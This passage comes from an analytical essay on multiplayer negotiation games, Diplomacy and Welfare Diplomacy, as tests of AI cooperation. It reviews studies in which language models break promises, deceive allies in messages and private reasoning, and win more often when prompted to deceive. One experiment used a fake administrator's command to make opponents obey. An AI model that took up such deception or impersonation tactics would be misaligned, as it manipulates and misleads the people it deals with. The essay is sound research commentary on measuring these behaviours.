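
w + (1 − w)d > 1/2.

If a failed betrayal would leave the traitor with nothing, d is 0 and the betrayal needs a better than even chance of success. If failure would only let a third power survive into a three-way draw, d is 1/3 and the betrayal needs only a better than one in four chance. An alliance is therefore safest when neither ally could win quickly and the victim of a betrayal could still do serious damage.

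The scoring rule also affects whether allies attack each other. Suppose two allies hold 16 centres each and a third power holds 2. Under draw-size scoring, an ally who takes one centre from the other gains nothing unless the capture helps it win the game or remove a survivor. Both allies have a reason to eliminate the third power, since a two-way draw gives each of them half the points rather than a third. Under sum-of-squares scoring, taking one centre from an ally raises the attacker's share of a draw from about 50 to 56 per cent and cuts the victim's to about 43. The allies then have a reason to attack each other even if neither hopes to win.

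### Balancing against the leader

Former enemies can also become allies when another player is close to winning. Suppose three players hold 15, 11 and 8 centres. It makes more sense for the second player to protect the smallest power than to help the leader attack it, because the leader needs only three of those eight centres to win, and the second player would then get nothing. Calhamer recalled a postal game in which the second player protected the smallest power in this way.

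Scholars of international relations call this *balancing*, and some have modelled it with game theory. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook suppose that states try to maximise a resource that, like supply centres in Diplomacy, also measures their ability to overcome their adversaries. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), they assume that leaders temper their desire for resources with the goal of keeping their countries alive. A Diplomacy player faces the same trade-off when a joint attack would gain more centres but bring an ally within reach of victory.

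Balancing can keep a constant-sum system stable, meaning that no state is about to lose its independence. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* shows that such systems can be stable with two to five competing states, and that conflict can make them more stable. But formal models differ on how strong the tendency to balance is. One reason to doubt its strength is that in Diplomacy, each player in a coalition against the leader would prefer the others to do the defending. A player who moves a unit away from the front to seize a partner's centre may gain if the front holds, but if several players do this, the leader wins.

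A coalition against the leading player loses its purpose once that player has fallen back. Another player may then be the most dangerous, and the members may need new partners. Changing sides is often good play, so the number of broken alliances in Diplomacy reflects strategy as well as trustworthiness.

### The case for testing cooperation in zero-sum games

Hughes and colleagues think researchers should study zero-sum games with many players more, because these games combine competition with the need for allies. They see two practical advantages in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go. Success is clear, since a program either beats strong players or doesn't, and the number of possible positions gives a rough ranking of difficulty. But a player with a minimax strategy never has to adapt to the opponent. The minimax theorem has no general equivalent for three or more players, so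 a player who wants to win must work out whom to trust, which alliance to join and when to leave it.

Players don't have to choose allies in purely cooperative games, where everyone is already on the same side, or in team games such as football, where they must coordinate with teammates they didn't choose. General-sum games can include all the difficulties of forming alliances, but Hughes and colleagues point out that these games have no standard measure of how well a group of agents has performed. If one program earns more for itself and another earns more for everybody, it isn't obvious which is better. In a zero-sum game, a player's share of the fixed total is simple to calculate.

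I find the case for zero-sum games stronger on partner choice than on measurement.

A player's share of the winnings depends on its opponents, and no strategy guarantees a good result against all of them. In Gifting, an agent that could sign contracts got 1/2 when only one of its two opponents could also sign them. Three such agents must average 1/3, so the average score in self-play, where the same model controls every player, cannot show whether the model has become better at forming alliances. To measure that, researchers have to test the model against different opponents and record whom it works with as well as how much it wins.

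## How language models behave in negotiation games with a single winner

When only one player can win, every ally is also a rival, which gives language models a reason to deceive and betray. But they may not do so, and it may not help them win. Researchers usually look for broken promises, where a player says it will do one thing and does another, or for deception, where a player tries to make someone believe something false. Either can occur without the other, because a player can break a promise by accident and can deceive without promising anything.

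### Cicero won mainly through strategy

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves. In an online Diplomacy league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

People disagreed about how honest Cicero was. It wrote its messages to match the moves it was planning, which suggests that they were usually honest when sent. But the Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery", and a player who later changes plans without telling an ally can mislead that ally as badly as one who lies.

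Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined Cicero's honesty in 24 games. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero controlled the other powers. The humans knew that a program was playing. They suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of the messages from Cicero and 7.1 per cent of those from other humans.

The researchers also used software to compare the moves players promised with the orders they gave. By this count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to each other. These figures are rough, because about half of the software's detections were wrong and it could not detect broader betrayals, such as abandoning an alliance. Still, they do not support the players' impression that Cicero lied twice as often as people.

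Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it controlled 99 of the 168 powers, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. The supply centre counts are clearer evidence of its strength. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres at the end of the game, while humans averaged 1.0.

Cicero was less impressive as a negotiator. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the talks, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient then changed plans to follow it. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero.

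In another 180 games, played entirely by copies of Cicero, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those that sent meaningful messages gained at most 0.2 centres more, on average, than those that sent random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Copies of Cicero rarely persuade each other, so these games don't measure how much a better negotiator would gain. Still, Cicero's record shows that a program can do very well in a single-winner game without being especially good at persuasion or deceit.

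### How often general-purpose models break promises

Duffy and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) used the harness described earlier to test 13 general-purpose models, rather than a specialist like Cicero. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Each game ended no later than the in-game year 1925.

The researchers then tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o sorted any promises in France's messages into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support for another power's units. If it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the promise with France's next orders to determine whether France had kept it.

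On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent, with the other two models in between. The rates varied greatly by type.

| Promises broken (%) | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| **Qwen3** | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| **Mistral-Small** | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
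| **Kimi-K2** | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows that the models understand how much a promise would limit their strategic options. In their view, the models keep promises that limit them little and break those that would limit them most.

### How much of this is incompetence?

Another explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can usually keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must choose the right unit, name the ally's move exactly and write a valid order. The harness makes this harder than necessary because the list of possible orders in its order-writing prompt leaves out support for other powers' units. The prompt includes a warning about this, but models still have to work those orders out from the map.

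Models are also bad at ordering support for another power in other tests. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Diplomacy games with models from 2024 and early 2025. With negotiation switched on, OpenAI's o1 succeeded with 85 per cent of its move orders but none of its orders to support another power. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the six models on these support orders, succeeding with 67 per cent. Some of the failures may be the ally's fault, since support achieves nothing if the ally makes a different move.

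The way Duffy and colleagues counted promises could also have inflated the rates:

- The first judge's instructions treat "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises, so a proposal that the other side turned down might count.
- They also include conditional promises. If Germany offers to help only if France withdraws, and France stays put, Germany hasn't betrayed anyone by withholding its help.
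- The second judge looked only at the next set of orders, so a promise about next year could look broken this year.

As a check on the judging, GPT-4o assessed the same 50 messages at three different settings. The three sets of judgements agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Because they all came from the same model, they could also share the same mistakes.

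Even so, incompetence probably doesn't explain the difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kimi-K2 made more promises of joint attacks, which all the models often broke. But if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48 per cent. The two models broke promises of offence and support at similar rates, but Kimi-K2 broke far more of its promises of defence and neutrality, many of which require only that a player not attack.

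In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered Italy to withdraw two armies and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in return. Italy complied, and France later invaded, a fairly clear betrayal. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that moving into Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion. In another game, Kimi-K2 gave in to demands while playing Turkey. It surrendered Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, and eventually agreed to disband its last unit in exchange for an "honorable exit".

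The published rates combine betrayals and mistakes, so they are a better measure of how far an ally can rely on a model than of how treacherous it is. The harness could help researchers separate betrayals from mistakes, because after each round of talks it prompts the model to record which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them.

The standard prompt, which tells each model to "achieve world domination" and expand aggressively, could also make models less likely to honour a pact than a neutral description of the rules would.

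### Does breaking promises help?

These results show no obvious link between broken promises and success. Duffy and colleagues scored each game by how long the model survived and how many centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. Kimi-K2, the least reliable of the four models, averaged 40.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most reliable, averaged 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1. Four models are too few to establish or rule out a relationship.

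Lies did sometimes work in a separate experiment. A model playing Turkey had to win over six powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small, that regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies improved relations more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, though lies succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The experiment covered one round of talks and one gullible model, so it shows that Turkey could improve a rival's stated attitude, but not that this would have helped it win.

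Negotiation can hurt a strong player. In SPIN-Bench's four-player games, o1 finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues suggest that heavy social interaction disrupts a model's planning. But a larger share of o1's moves and attacks succeeded when it could negotiate, which seems to count against that explanation.

Another possibility is that some models did worse in a single-winner game because they were too cooperative. In the harness of Duffy and colleagues, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, and other players liked o3 unusually well for its size. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. Something similar may have happened to o1, which sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one.

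### How models and people negotiate

Li and colleagues compared the style of messages written by models and by people. They used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in about 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy. The tactics included discussing moves, building rapport, apologising, reassuring and sharing information about other players.

People who used more of each tactic tended to gain more centres that year. The correlations were weak, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the gains. Better players may put more effort into their messages, and a player whose plans are going well has more to discuss.

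The researchers then gave three small models 1,000 situations from these games and asked them to reply to the last message. Magistral, the largest at 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three poorly matched people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

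We can learn little about betrayal from the study because none of its eight tactics is deception. The models also wrote single replies instead of playing whole games, so we can't tell whether they would have kept their promises or whether sounding more human would have helped them.

### Cooperate to Compete

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models and people over whole games. They designed a simplified version of the board game Risk in which four players compete for 12 territories. Ten territories form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two control movement between opposite corners. Each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins.

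There are only two such pairs of regions, so at least two players always want the same pair. Two players who want different pairs are natural allies, but each must eventually stop the other from finishing first. Players can see only the territories they hold or border, so they have difficulty telling which pair each of the others wants.

On each turn, a player can hold one private conversation of up to eight messages and help an opponent by placing up to two troops on their territory. Players can promise troops, share information or agree not to attack, but no deal is binding.

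The researchers used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In 82 games, one person played against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only. They ran 1,136 games in total, including later experiments.

People won 41.5 per cent of their games. A random mix of the six models, called the reference agents, won 22.0 per cent from the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, about the same as people.

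People were stingier than the reference agents, promising troops 0.06 times per deal against 0.38. They also seemed more inclined to haggle, with 56.3 per cent of their deals going through without a counteroffer compared with 67.6 per cent for the models, though this difference could be chance. According to the abstract, humans were significantly less reliable than models, but the results support this only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 per cent of its agreements. People kept 65.4 per cent, which was not significantly different from the reference agents' 70.2 per cent.

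The researchers used GPT-5.2 to check for deception in each model's messages and private reasoning. It classified the reference agents as deceiving the other player in 20.2 per cent of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as doing so in 31.2 per cent. There is no such figure for people, because nobody recorded their private thoughts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. A researcher who counted only broken promises would have judged it more honest than average. In one game, a player called Yellow misled others long before it broke a deal. It hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later turned on Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help again and betrayed it to win.

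These models' lying was partly prompted by their instructions, which call the negotiation tool "collude" and encourage them to use conversations to learn about others' strategies. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a game like this can lead a model to deceive in ways it would refuse to if asked directly.

### Testing whether deception pays

The researchers next changed the instructions of only one of the four players. They did this from 162 starting positions and compared the results with those of unmodified agents.

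| Change to one player | Games won (%) | Negotiations with deception (%) | Agreements kept (%) | Deals closed without a counteroffer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22.2 | 21.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 |
| **Cannot negotiate** | 12.3 | – | – | – |
| **Sticks to one partner** | 16.7 | 7.4 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| **Bargains harder** | 30.9 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 51.5 |
| **Seeks more support** | 30.9 | 22.9 | 69.6 | 55.2 |
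| **Deceives when necessary** | 32.7 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 60.6 |

The player who couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often as before. The other three could still make deals with each other, so the drop reflects the disadvantage of being left out and doesn't show that negotiation benefits all four players.

The player told to deceive won 53 games instead of 36. This is the best evidence so far that deception can help a player win a single-winner game, but it is weakened by the results for other strategies. Bargaining harder and seeking more support each led to 50 wins, and the support-seeking player improved with almost no change in how often it deceived or kept its agreements.

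The deception prompt instructed the model to convince others that whatever benefited the model was in their interests too, which means being more persuasive as well as less honest. The model then negotiated with more opponents and closed fewer deals without a counteroffer. All three successful prompts led to fewer of these quick deals, so some of the extra wins may have come from tougher bargaining.

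The statistical evidence for the gains is also weak. O'Neill and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017 for the deception prompt, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the prompt had no effect. But they tested five changes. A simple correction for this lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the results meets it.

The deceptive player also had opponents that were easy to deceive. They were models that reached a deal in about 94 per cent of their negotiations, usually without haggling, and nobody had warned them that one player would lie. If all four players followed the deception prompt, each would still win a quarter of the games on average. They might also stop believing one another and lose the benefits of working together against a leader.

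Newer models are sometimes less trusting. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on 54 two-player war games among 15 models, including GPT-5.5. The models sent each other many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them. They agreed to peace, which ends the game in a draw, only once. Ultimatums were the only kind of diplomacy that led to a victory. We would expect less trust than in a four-player game, because two players have no third party to ally against. According to the study, GPT-5.5 won through consistent play, though it played only seven matches.

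### What the experiments say about single-winner games

The prompting experiment shows that a model playing against trusting opponents can probably win more often when prompted to deceive them. It doesn't show that deception helps because the game has a single winner. To test this, researchers would need to run the same prompts in a version of the game that several players can win, much as Mukobi and colleagues compared two versions of Diplomacy.

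Models also break promises in other kinds of games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in six standard games from game theory, with groups of three to ten players. The models publicly announced what they would do before choosing their actions, and they readily broke their word when it served their interests. Each game lasted only one round, so a liar had no reputation to protect, which may matter as much as the number of winners.

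The prompting experiment also cannot show what a model would learn from playing such games many times. The researchers told the model to deceive, but a model in training would have to discover deception for itself. Training would reinforce whatever won, which in this game could just as well be asking for more troops. The result would also depend on the opponents. A model might learn to lie to trusting opponents, but lying might stop working if they learned from their losses. O'Neill and colleagues raise the related concern that a model trained only against copies of itself may not learn to handle opponents with different aims and weaknesses.

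## Welfare Diplomacy: what its rules change and which equilibria follow

In Welfare Diplomacy, players earn points for the supply centres they hold and lose points for the units they keep on the board. The map and the rules of movement are the same as in ordinary Diplomacy. All seven players can score well at the same time if they can disarm without tempting one another to attack.

### Three requirements for a test of cooperation

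Mukobi and colleagues designed the variant to meet three requirements. The most basic is that all the players can do better by working together and that doing so is rational for each of them. One way to check this is to look for a Nash equilibrium that is better for everyone than another. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has one if the players care enough about the future, but the single-round game does not.

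Good outcomes should also take skill to reach. A game in which everyone wins a prize if they all press the same obvious button has good and bad equilibria, but it is a poor test of the ability to cooperate.

Mukobi and colleagues also require that skilled play depend more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or on deals between some players at the expense of the rest. They want a test that helps researchers make models better at cooperating without making them equally better at cheating.

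Finally, the game should have bargaining problems, so that researchers can see whether players agree on how to share the gains, and how bad the outcome is if they don't.

Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Its payoffs have a fixed total, so the seven players can't all gain by cooperating and have no bargaining problem as a group. Smaller groups can still have one. For example, two allies may disagree about who should get Belgium, and both suffer if they fight over it.

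The argument about betrayal and collusion is weaker, especially on betrayal. Any alliance in Standard Diplomacy does come at the expense of the other players, which supports the point about collusion. But Mukobi and colleagues also think it reasonable to expect skilled players to put much of their effort into deception, and Cicero's record counts against this, since it beat most of its human opponents while breaking few promises.

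### The three rule changes

Welfare Diplomacy changes the ordinary rules in three ways:

- After each Winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to the number of centres they control minus the number of units they have on the board.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, and capturing 18 centres no longer ends it.
- Each player's aim is to collect as many Welfare Points as possible, and nobody wins or loses.

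Players also need a way to disarm, since the ordinary rules remove only surplus units. Under the rules that Mukobi and colleagues gave to language models, a player can either disband or build any number of units in Winter, but not both, and still cannot have more units than centres. Players never lose points they have already earned.

Suppose France captures Spain and Portugal in 1901, which brings it to five centres, and then disarms over the next two years.

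| Year | Centres | Units left after Winter | Points that year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1901** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **1902** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **1903** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Over three years, France would have scored nothing if it had built two more units in 1901 and kept all five. It would have scored 15 if it had disbanded all its units in 1901 and nobody had attacked.

The seven players' combined points in any year equal the number of centres they own minus the number of units on the board. This total is zero if everyone builds as many units as they can, and 34 if the players own every centre and have no units. Over ten years the total can range from 0 to 340, which makes the game general-sum. Taking a neutral centre adds to the total, but taking another player's centre only moves a point between players.

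Conquest is still tempting because a centre captured with seven years left is worth seven points if the player can hold it without a guard. A player who disarms therefore needs some reason to think that the neighbours won't attack, such as a unit kept at home or an agreement that other players will help to enforce.

The rules also leave room for the kind of collusion that Mukobi and colleagues want to avoid. Suppose six powers conquer Italy, divide its centres and then disarm. From then on, the seven players together earn 34 points a year, the same as if they had left Italy alone, but Italy gets nothing. Once the players own every centre and have no units, they are dividing a fixed total, much as in Standard Diplomacy. The game is general-sum because players can earn more in total by reaching that state quickly and without wasting points on armies.

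Players must also aim to maximise their own points, since trying to finish ahead of the others would make the game zero-sum again. Mukobi and colleagues explicitly told the models that their goal was to score as many points as possible, rather than more than anyone else.

### Why not just score centres differently?

Researchers could make Diplomacy general-sum with a smaller change, by ending the game after a set number of turns and giving each player the square root of the number of centres they hold instead of a share of a fixed pot. Mukobi and colleagues considered and rejected this option.

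Under square-root scoring, two players with five centres each have a combined score of √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If one takes four centres from the other, their combined score falls to √9 + √1 = 4. Each extra centre is worth less than the one before, so the winner of a war gains less than the other player loses.

This discourages wars that each side is equally likely to win. Suppose a player with five centres can start a war that will leave them with nine if they win and one if they lose. They score about 2.24 if they keep the peace, and 3p + (1 − p) on average if they fight, where p is their chance of winning. The war is worth starting only if p is above about 62 per cent.

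Mukobi and colleagues accept that the square-root game might partly meet their requirements, with better and worse equilibria, little betrayal and some bargaining problems. But they suspect that it would demand much less cooperation than Welfare Diplomacy, because players could take the neutral centres and then leave their units in place until near the end. Players lose no points by keeping an army in the square-root game, so everyone can stay fully armed and safe. In Welfare Diplomacy, players give up a point a year for each unit they keep as a guard, and those who want the points have to agree on who disarms, when, and what happens to anyone who cheats.

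They did not test the square-root game, so the comparison is a prediction, but the arithmetic supports it. In the example above, avoiding war raises the two players' total by about 12 per cent, whereas fully armed players in Welfare Diplomacy score zero.

### Disarmament on a simplified board

The full game is too complicated to solve, so Mukobi and colleagues analysed a much smaller one. Each player has one home centre, which holds one unit, and one neutral centre. All the neutral centres border one another, but each home centre borders only its own neutral centre, so an attacker must pass through a neighbour's neutral centre to reach their home.

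The players follow this plan in a game of T years:

1. Everyone takes their own neutral centre in the first year.
2. Nobody moves again until the Winter of year k, when everyone disbands their only unit.
3. If a player breaks the plan, the others seize that player's centres.

Before year k, each player has two centres and one unit and so earns one point a year. From year k onwards, each earns two. The total for each player is

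T + (T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1.

In a ten-year game, each player gets 11 points if they all disarm in year 10, 16 if they disarm in year 5 and 20 if they disarm in year 1. (In the body of the paper, Mukobi and colleagues write that players who wait until the last year can collect points only then. The formula in their appendix correctly includes the single point from each earlier year.)

Every player loses a point for each year of delay, so each plan Pareto-dominates the plan to disarm a year later. Mukobi and colleagues prove that, with at least six players, all of these plans except k = T − 2 are Nash equilibria. Unlike Standard Diplomacy, the simplified game therefore has a series of equilibria, each better for everyone than the next.

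The plan in which players wait until the last year to disband is the easiest to enforce and needs only three players. Everyone has a unit in their neutral centre, and one attacker cannot dislodge it. A player can gain only by disbanding early, which earns one extra point that Winter. But two of the other players can occupy the undefended centres the following year, so disbanding early leaves the player no better off.

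Disarming sooner earns players more welfare points but requires more cooperation. Because nobody has a unit left to stop an attack, the players have to rearm and act together after someone has cheated.

### What happens to a player who keeps its army

Suppose six players, A to F, agree to disarm in year 5 of a ten-year game. In Winter, B to F disband their units. A keeps the unit in its neutral centre and builds a second one at home. A now has two centres and two units, so it scores nothing that year, when it would have scored two points if it had disarmed.

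In year 6, A can move unopposed because the others cannot build until Winter. One of its units passes through B's neutral centre in Spring and takes B's home in Fall. The other passes through A's own neutral centre and takes C's home. A then holds four centres, disbands one unit and scores 3.

B can't rearm in the same Winter because A occupies its only home centre, but C, D, E and F can each build one unit. In Spring of year 7 they move towards their neutral centres, and in Fall they can attack the centres next to them. They can't reach the two home centres that A holds, which are one move further away. A may still have four centres at the end of the year if it blocks some attacks and captures a replacement for any centre it loses. If it then disbands its last unit, it scores 4.

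That leaves A undefended against several armed opponents, who take all four of its centres in year 8.

| Year | A's points | A's points under the plan | A's running gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **6** | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| **7** | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| **8** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **9** | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| **10** | 0 | 2 | −5 |

Including the four points it earned in the first four years, A finishes with 11 instead of 16. Other choices don't give A a higher final total. If A keeps its last unit in year 7, it earns one point fewer, and the others can still drive the unit back and take most of A's centres.

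The table also shows why the plan fails when k = T − 2. If the game ended after year 7, two years after everyone else disarmed, A would have 11 points instead of 10, and the others would have no time to retaliate. If everyone disarmed one year before the end, A could at best break even, by scoring zero and then four points instead of two each year. If they disarmed in the last year, A would lose points by keeping its army.

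The number of players matters because the victims have to rebuild from nothing. A can capture at most one rival's home in the first year, so with six players at least four opponents can rearm. Mukobi and colleagues work through the positions that can follow and find enough punishers in each. A seventh player would add another punisher. The proof doesn't cover games with fewer than six players, so the plan may or may not work in them.

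### How much a late attack can gain

The same arithmetic gives a limit for any board. A unit costs its owner a point each Winter that it stays, and it can capture at most one centre a year, because centres change hands only after the Fall turn. Suppose a player builds a unit, uses it to raid undefended centres for the last y years of the game and disbands it at the end. The unit costs y points. The first captured centre pays y points, the second y − 1 and so on, for a total of y(y + 1)/2. If nobody resists, the raid gains at most

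y(y + 1)/2 − y = y(y − 1)/2.

A raid in the final year alone breaks even, so a player who cared only about their own points would have no reason to do it. A player who wanted to finish ahead of others would still raid, because the victim loses a point for each lost centre. A raid over the last two years gains up to one point per unit, and a raid over the last three gains up to three.

Longer raids give the victims more time to rearm, so a raid is most dangerous when there is just enough time for the raider to gain and too little for the others to respond. On the simplified board, a player who has disarmed can rebuild only one unit, and all its opponents can rebuild before that unit reaches their homes, so a player never gains by rearming late. On the full map, most powers have three home centres and could build three units at once. Their neighbours could do the same, but help from the far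 side of Europe might arrive too late.

The length of the game therefore matters a good deal. Mukobi and colleagues mostly used ten-year games. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy in an evaluation of machine translation. The last two years are half of a four-year game, and players have less to gain from a long peace and less to fear from retaliation.

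### The contested centre

The players on the simplified board all agree that the best plan is to disarm at once. To create a bargaining problem, Mukobi and colleagues changed the board so that two players, A and B, share one neutral centre, while every other player still has its own.

If B takes the shared centre and everyone disarms in the first year, B earns two points a year and A earns one, for totals of 20 and 10 in a ten-year game. If A takes it, the scores are reversed. Mukobi and colleagues prove that both outcomes are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria, except in three-year games. Neither player can do better by starting a war afterwards, but each prefers the equilibrium in which it holds the shared centre.

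If both players try to move into the centre, neither succeeds, because equally strong attacks cancel each other. Suppose each player decides at the start whether to insist on the centre for the whole game or give it up. Player A's points come first in each cell.

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 10, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **A insists** | 20, 10 | 0, 0 |

When both players insist, each has one centre and one unit that makes no progress, so both score zero. A player who gives way scores more than that, so each has a reason to seem stubborn and hope the other backs down.

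They might take turns holding the centre instead. If B held it for the first five years and A for the last five, B would score 15. A would score 14, because it would lose a point by having to build a unit in the fifth Winter to take over the centre. B would also have to trust A not to move that unit any further.

If players could transfer points, B could avoid the waste by keeping the centre and giving A five of its 20 points. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade Welfare Points directly, but they got mixed reactions from Diplomacy players to their list of possible extra rules and adopted none of them.

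*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains why some bargaining problems are harder than others. A and B are in the same position, so they could toss a coin that both can see. Each would get 15 points on average, and any principle of fairness that treats the players alike would recommend the coin toss.

Fairness is less clear when the players' positions differ. In one of their examples, two players can agree on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first agreement has the higher total, and the second is better for the worse-off player. A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product, 4.5, is higher than the 4 that either agreement gives. Two players who both sincerely try to be fair can therefore end up with nothing because they follow different principles.

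Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods meant to encourage cooperation failed in such games when separately trained agents followed incompatible principles about what to aim for. Agents that could switch between principles cooperated more often, but an inflexible agent can exploit them by holding out for the agreement it prefers.

The Diplomacy map is hard to divide fairly. Its 34 centres can't be shared equally among seven powers, so in the most even split six powers get five centres and one gets four. Russia starts with four, so it would gain at most one neutral centre, while most powers would gain two. Russia could reasonably argue that every power should gain the same number instead.

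Mukobi and colleagues point to the Balkans as a likely source of disputes. Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy could all claim some of the four neutral centres there: Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. The proof concerns two players in identical positions, so it shows that disagreement is possible but not how hard such a dispute would be to settle.

### Would the players carry out their threats?

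The proofs cover only the simplified boards. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game has similar equilibria, in which players take the neutral centres and then disarm on a schedule that gives nobody a reason to attack. That seems plausible to me, but enforcement could be easier or harder on the full map, where some powers sit in corners, fleets and armies can reach different places, and not every power borders every other.

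The threats may also not be credible. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by breaking the plan if the others respond as promised, even if the others would not want to respond that way when the time came. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the players' strategies are still in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including after somebody has cheated. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be subgame-perfect.

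In the example above, when A attacks B and C in year 6, D still has both its centres and no units, so it earns two points a year. If it builds a unit to help punish A, it drops to one. D may still build one because it could make up the loss by capturing a centre from A, or because it fears that A will attack it next. But if C, E and F can stop A without help, D does better by staying out. If C, E and F reason the same way, nobody punishes A, and if A expects that, the threat of punishment won't deter it.

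The theorem shows that no single player can gain by breaking the plan, but it does not rule out a group gaining by breaking it together. Two neighbours who secretly agreed to keep their armies would face fewer opponents and could support each other's attacks.

The players also decide how long the punishment lasts. In the example, the others take everything A has and never give it back. They could instead let A return to the plan after a while. Mukobi and colleagues note that forgiveness leads to higher welfare after a breach but takes more skill, because the players have to rebuild trust.

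Even if every threat were credible, the theorem would not predict peace, because disarming only in the last year is also an equilibrium. A player who expects the others to stay armed has good reason to stay armed too. The proofs show that skilled cooperators could achieve peace, but experiments are needed to find out whether players do.

### What Diplomacy players expected

Before settling the rules, Mukobi and colleagues asked for comments on several Diplomacy forums and chat servers, offering small prizes for the most useful answers. The respondents had not played the variant, so they were guessing from their knowledge of ordinary Diplomacy.

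They liked the design overall and expected more cooperation than usual, with more stable alliances and agreements to disarm or to share centres. They thought defence would have a slight advantage over attack. But they thought many familiar strategies would still work, since holding more centres is good under either set of rules. They predicted that players would build up and expand in the early years with little disarmament, cooperate more in the middle of the game, and disband heavily near the end to collect points.

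Most importantly, the forum players thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and keep it. They doubted that disbanding every unit would be a good strategy and still expected betrayals late in the game. In the best equilibrium on the simplified board, by contrast, everyone disarms in the first year and nobody attacks. The forum players' prediction fits the game's scoring, since a late raid can benefit the attacker if the victims have too little time to respond.

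Some respondents also worried about *stalemate lines*, sets of positions that no attacker can break, which players can sometimes form in Diplomacy. One respondent pointed out that a country behind such a line could disband its spare units and collect points for the rest of the game, regardless of what anyone else did. That player would score well through good defence, with little need for trust or negotiation. If this were common, high scores would be weaker evidence of cooperation than the simplified game suggests.

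The respondents also thought the new rules would favour England, France, Russia and Turkey over Austria and Germany. If so, a model's score would depend partly on which power it played, as it does in the ordinary game.

Welfare Diplomacy has no community of skilled human players who could settle these questions. Mukobi and colleagues count this as a drawback, because records of human games were essential for building programs that play Standard Diplomacy well. Without such players, there is also no human standard for judging how much disarmament, or how many late betrayals, good play involves.

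## What the Welfare Diplomacy experiments measured and found

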